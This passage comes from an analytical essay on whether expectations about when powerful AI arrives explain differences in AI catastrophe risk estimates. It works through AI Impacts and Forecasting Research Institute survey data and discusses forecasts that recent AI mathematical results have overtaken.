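That match is probably a coincidence. The true slope could be anywhere from zero to about three points a year, and a straight line would imply that people who expect AGI in 2057 put the risk at zero. The two surveys also used different milestones and took place more than two years apart. Still, the calculation shows that timelines could have a large effect across groups even if the correlation among safety leaders is weak.

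Selection could also have weakened the link between early AGI dates and high risk estimates among the safety leaders. People who expect AGI late have less reason to make AI safety their career unless they think the danger is very high, while people who expect it within a few years might join the field even if they think the danger is moderate. The group would then contain few people who expect AGI late and think the risk is low, although such people may be common elsewhere.

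Combining different groups can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the sample also included 59 sceptics who on average expect AGI in 2060, with a standard deviation of ten years, and put the risk at 1%. The correlation across all 118 people would be about −0.6, even if dates and risk estimates were unrelated within each group. It would come entirely from the differences between the two groups, whatever caused them. A strong correlation in a mixed sample is therefore weak evidence that timelines affect anyone's risk estimate, unless it also appears within the groups.

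### A correlation that nobody seems to have published

The AI Impacts data could provide a much better test than either of the smaller surveys. Its respondents vary widely in their timelines, work in the same field, and mostly have no special involvement in AI safety. Usable forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive came from 1,714 people, and nearly all respondents answered a question about extinction, so roughly 1,600 people should have done both. A correlation between timelines and extinction estimates would then have a margin of error of only about 0.05.

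The anonymised answers are public, but no analysis relating individual timelines to individual risk estimates seems to have appeared. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the timing questions, examining how to turn each person's answers into a full probability distribution and how to combine the distributions. The code is open for anyone to use, according to the work's announcement, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

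An analysis of the correlation between timelines and estimates of catastrophe would have to allow for how AI Impacts asked about timelines. It randomly assigned respondents to one of two forms of the question. Half named the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years. The other half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years. Because the assignment was random, this difference is not evidence that one group really expects AI sooner. Mixing the two forms would add noise and make the correlation look weaker than it is, so it would be better to calculate it separately for each.

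The same data could show whether timelines explain why people who had thought a lot about AI's effects gave higher risk estimates. If the gap between 9% and 5% disappeared among researchers with similar timelines, that would be the first direct support for the timeline explanation from a large sample. About 280 respondents also estimated how likely AI is to become vastly better than humans within two years of reaching high-level machine intelligence. Comparing their answers with their extinction estimates would test McCluskey's suggestion, made after the 2022 tournament, that people disagree about risk mainly because they disagree about how powerful AI will become.

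## What happened to risk estimates when timelines changed

Between 2022 and 2026, AI researchers and superforecasters both moved their predicted dates for powerful AI years earlier. If shorter timelines raise risk estimates, both groups' estimates of catastrophe should also have risen, with the largest increases among the people whose dates moved most.

The risk estimates could stay flat even if timelines matter a lot, because the events that shorten timelines can also change people's minds about safety. Suppose an impressive new model leads a forecaster to raise the chance of AGI by 2070 from 20% to 40%. Governments respond to the same model by starting to regulate AI, so the forecaster halves their estimate of the risk if AGI arrives, from 6% to 3%. AGI's contribution to the overall estimate stays at 1.2 percentage points. Three concerned participants in the 2023 debate lowered their estimates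 for roughly this reason.

Bad news can mislead in the opposite direction, by making AGI seem both nearer and more dangerous.

Researchers could separate these effects by asking the same people in each round for their timelines, their overall risk estimate and their estimate of the risk if AGI arrives in a fixed period. If the last estimate changed, it would mean they had changed their minds about the danger itself. No repeated survey seems to have collected all three.

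### AI researchers in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts surveyed 738 researchers in summer 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, with mostly identical questions. Grace and colleagues compare the results with those of a similar survey from 2016:

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
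| Extremely bad long-run outcome, median probability | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, mean probability | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Extremely good long-run outcome, median probability | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share wanting society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. The median may have hidden a change, since many people probably answered exactly 5%. But the mean fell, and the share of worried respondents fell by ten points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance in samples this large.

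This tests only one way timelines can affect risk, which is that an earlier date leaves less time to prepare. AI Impacts asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and set no deadline for the outcome, so an earlier date couldn't raise their risk estimates by making arrival more likely or by adding years of exposure.

If researchers thought the risk halved with every five years of delay, bringing the date forward by 13 years would have raised a 5% estimate to about 30%. Halving every ten years would have raised it to about 12%, and halving every twenty years to about 8%. The actual answers suggest that researchers don't believe preparation reduces the risk very quickly, unless other news cancelled out the effect. They are weak evidence about forecasts with a deadline, like those in the 2022 tournament.

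In the 14 months between the surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, many people signed two open letters about AI's dangers, and governments began to discuss regulation. The letters could have made researchers more worried, while the prospect of regulation could have reassured them.

The 13-year shift may also overstate how much researchers changed their minds about timelines. Both surveys included 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay. The expected dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the dates moved later. But respondents already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so those dates had less room to move.

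Different people answered in each round. AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six publication venues in 2023. Respondents from the added venues had similar opinions to the others, so recruitment probably doesn't explain the results. AI Impacts also changed the order of some questions, which could have affected the answers. In a separate 2019 survey, 524 researchers from the original two conferences gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 2%, so the median can vary by a few points between surveys.

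Between 2016 and 2022, researchers became less optimistic about AI without expecting high-level machine intelligence much sooner. Their forecast date for it moved by only one year, but their median probability of an extremely good outcome halved, and many more of them wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

There is no later round to compare, because AI Impacts has not published its 2024 results.

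### The same panelists nine months apart

LEAP allows a better comparison because many of the same people answered twice. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. They used a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8, agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Each panelist gave a probability for each level. Among those who answered both times, the average expected levels were:

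| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank by about half in nine months. In 2025, superforecasters most often thought AI would be a technology of the decade, but by 2026 they most often put it level with electricity. If timelines explain why the groups disagree about risk, superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe should have risen more than experts' over the same months.

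Comparing changes in each panelist's answers would be a sharper test. About 15% of panelists raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by that much. If timelines drive risk estimates, those who raised their forecast should have become more worried about catastrophe, and those who lowered it less worried. But FRI does not seem to have asked the panel about catastrophe in 2025, so there are no earlier individual estimates to compare. FRI could still check whether panelists who expected a larger impact in the eighth wave gave higher risk estimates in the ninth, a month later.

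Silver's scale is also an imperfect measure of timelines. Level 10 means that AI's impact by 2040 rivals the rise of humans, which could include AI taking humanity's place. Some people would count that as a catastrophe, so any link between forecasts on this scale and risk estimates could be partly circular. In 2026 experts gave level 10 an average probability of 11%, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%.

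### Comparing 2022 with 2026

The 2022 tournament and LEAP's ninth wave used the same definition of an AI catastrophe. In 2022, the median superforecaster estimate of the chance of one by 2100 was 2.13%. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the ninth wave does not include a superforecaster median to compare with that figure.

The timeline explanation does suggest roughly what superforecasters should now think about extinction. In the survey after the tournament, they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, and their answers implied an extinction risk by 2100 of 1% if it arrived by then and about 0.11% if it didn't. In 2026 they gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it arrives. That puts the chance at about 40% by 2047 and perhaps 60% by 2070. If they still thought AGI as dangerous as before, their overall estimate would now be:

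0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 0.11% ≈ 0.64%

The calculated 0.64% is almost three times superforecasters' 2022 estimate of 0.225%, but only about a third of the 2% that AI experts gave that year. A new estimate well above 0.64% would suggest that superforecasters had also come to see AGI as more dangerous. If their new estimate were still close to 0.225%, they might now think AGI is safer, or their 2022 answers might not have reflected what they believed. The calculation is rough because LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, which makes it an easier milestone than the one in the 2022 survey.

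Experts' estimates for the same deadlines went down. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.35% by 2030 and 5% by 2050, while LEAP's experts gave 0.3% and 2% in 2026. This drop doesn't show that shorter timelines made experts less worried, because FRI recruited the two groups very differently and LEAP's experts had four fewer years left before each deadline.

### How far forecasters underestimated AI

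When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's short-run forecasts, superforecasters turned out to have underestimated AI progress by more than experts had. The two groups had given these probabilities to the actual results on four measures:

| Measure | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
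| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same advances in language models probably raised all four scores, so the evidence is much weaker.

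Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. At first, both AI experts and superforecasters gave forecasts that were too low. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

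The tournament's experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected faster progress across technologies. They also expected more progress than superforecasters did on green hydrogen and direct air capture of carbon dioxide, where their higher forecasts were less accurate. Experts predicted that direct air capture would remove 0.60 million tonnes in 2024 and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

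If two people still disagree about risk after assuming the same arrival date, the AI results can't settle their disagreement. Someone who expects AI to be capable and safe would predict the same score on a mathematics benchmark as someone who expects it to be capable and deadly.

When FRI divided participants into four equal groups by accuracy, the groups' median risk estimates for 2100 did not consistently rise or fall from the least accurate group to the most accurate. A consistent trend could have been indirect evidence about the danger.

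The check could easily have missed a real relationship. A score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, especially when many of them concern unlikely events that did not happen. Predicting no change beat the typical participant. If the true correlation between forecasting skill and estimates of AI risk were 0.3, and only 30% of the variation in accuracy scores reflected skill, the measured correlation would be about 0.16. With 169 participants, its margin of error would be about 0.15.

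The score also combines accuracy on AI with accuracy on hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. A participant who expected little to change could do well overall while being badly wrong about AI. A more useful test for the timeline question would be whether people who predicted AI progress well gave higher estimates of AI risk. Even if they did, shorter timelines might be the reason, so the comparison would need to hold timelines fixed.

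More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The answer will again be evidence mainly about timelines.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

AI has also progressed faster than some of LEAP's much newer forecasts predicted. In the panel's second wave, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and 20% by 2030, according to a summary by Bazir.

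The wave closed on 15 September 2025. Less than a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the solution shows that the equations can sometimes "blow up", or break down. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. By December, AI had helped solve several Millennium Prize problems, though Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reported that nobody had yet received a prize for them.

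It is not very surprising when an event with a 20% chance happens, but this one came early. If the panel's 20% were spread evenly over the period to the end of 2030, only about 4% would fall in the first year. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey had expected an even longer wait. Solving a Millennium Prize Problem was one of the few tasks, out of 39, that they thought would probably take AI more than ten years.

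LEAP's forecasts of AI's ability to complete long software tasks were nearly out of date before the eighth wave closed. Panelists predicted how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time it takes a person. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the wave opened in April. On 8 May, METR published its result for the Mythos preview, which was 3 hours and 6 minutes.

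Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were close on most of the benchmarks it covered. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. The one large miss was on the hacking benchmark Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

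The panel's latest published forecasts predate the mathematical results of autumn 2026. The tenth wave closed on 7 July, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers AI's possible benefits, with no new estimates of AGI dates or catastrophe. Panelists may therefore now expect AGI sooner than the panel's published median dates. If both groups have shortened their timelines equally, the change would do little to explain why their risk estimates differ.

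A new survey wave could still provide an unusually clean test. A proof about fluid equations is strong evidence that AI is becoming more capable, but little evidence about whether AI can be controlled or whether governments will respond well. If the proof led panelists to expect AGI sooner and they raised their estimates of catastrophe at the same time, timelines would be a likely reason. FRI would have needed to ask for both estimates shortly before and shortly after the announcement, because other news about AI safety and regulation comes out every month.
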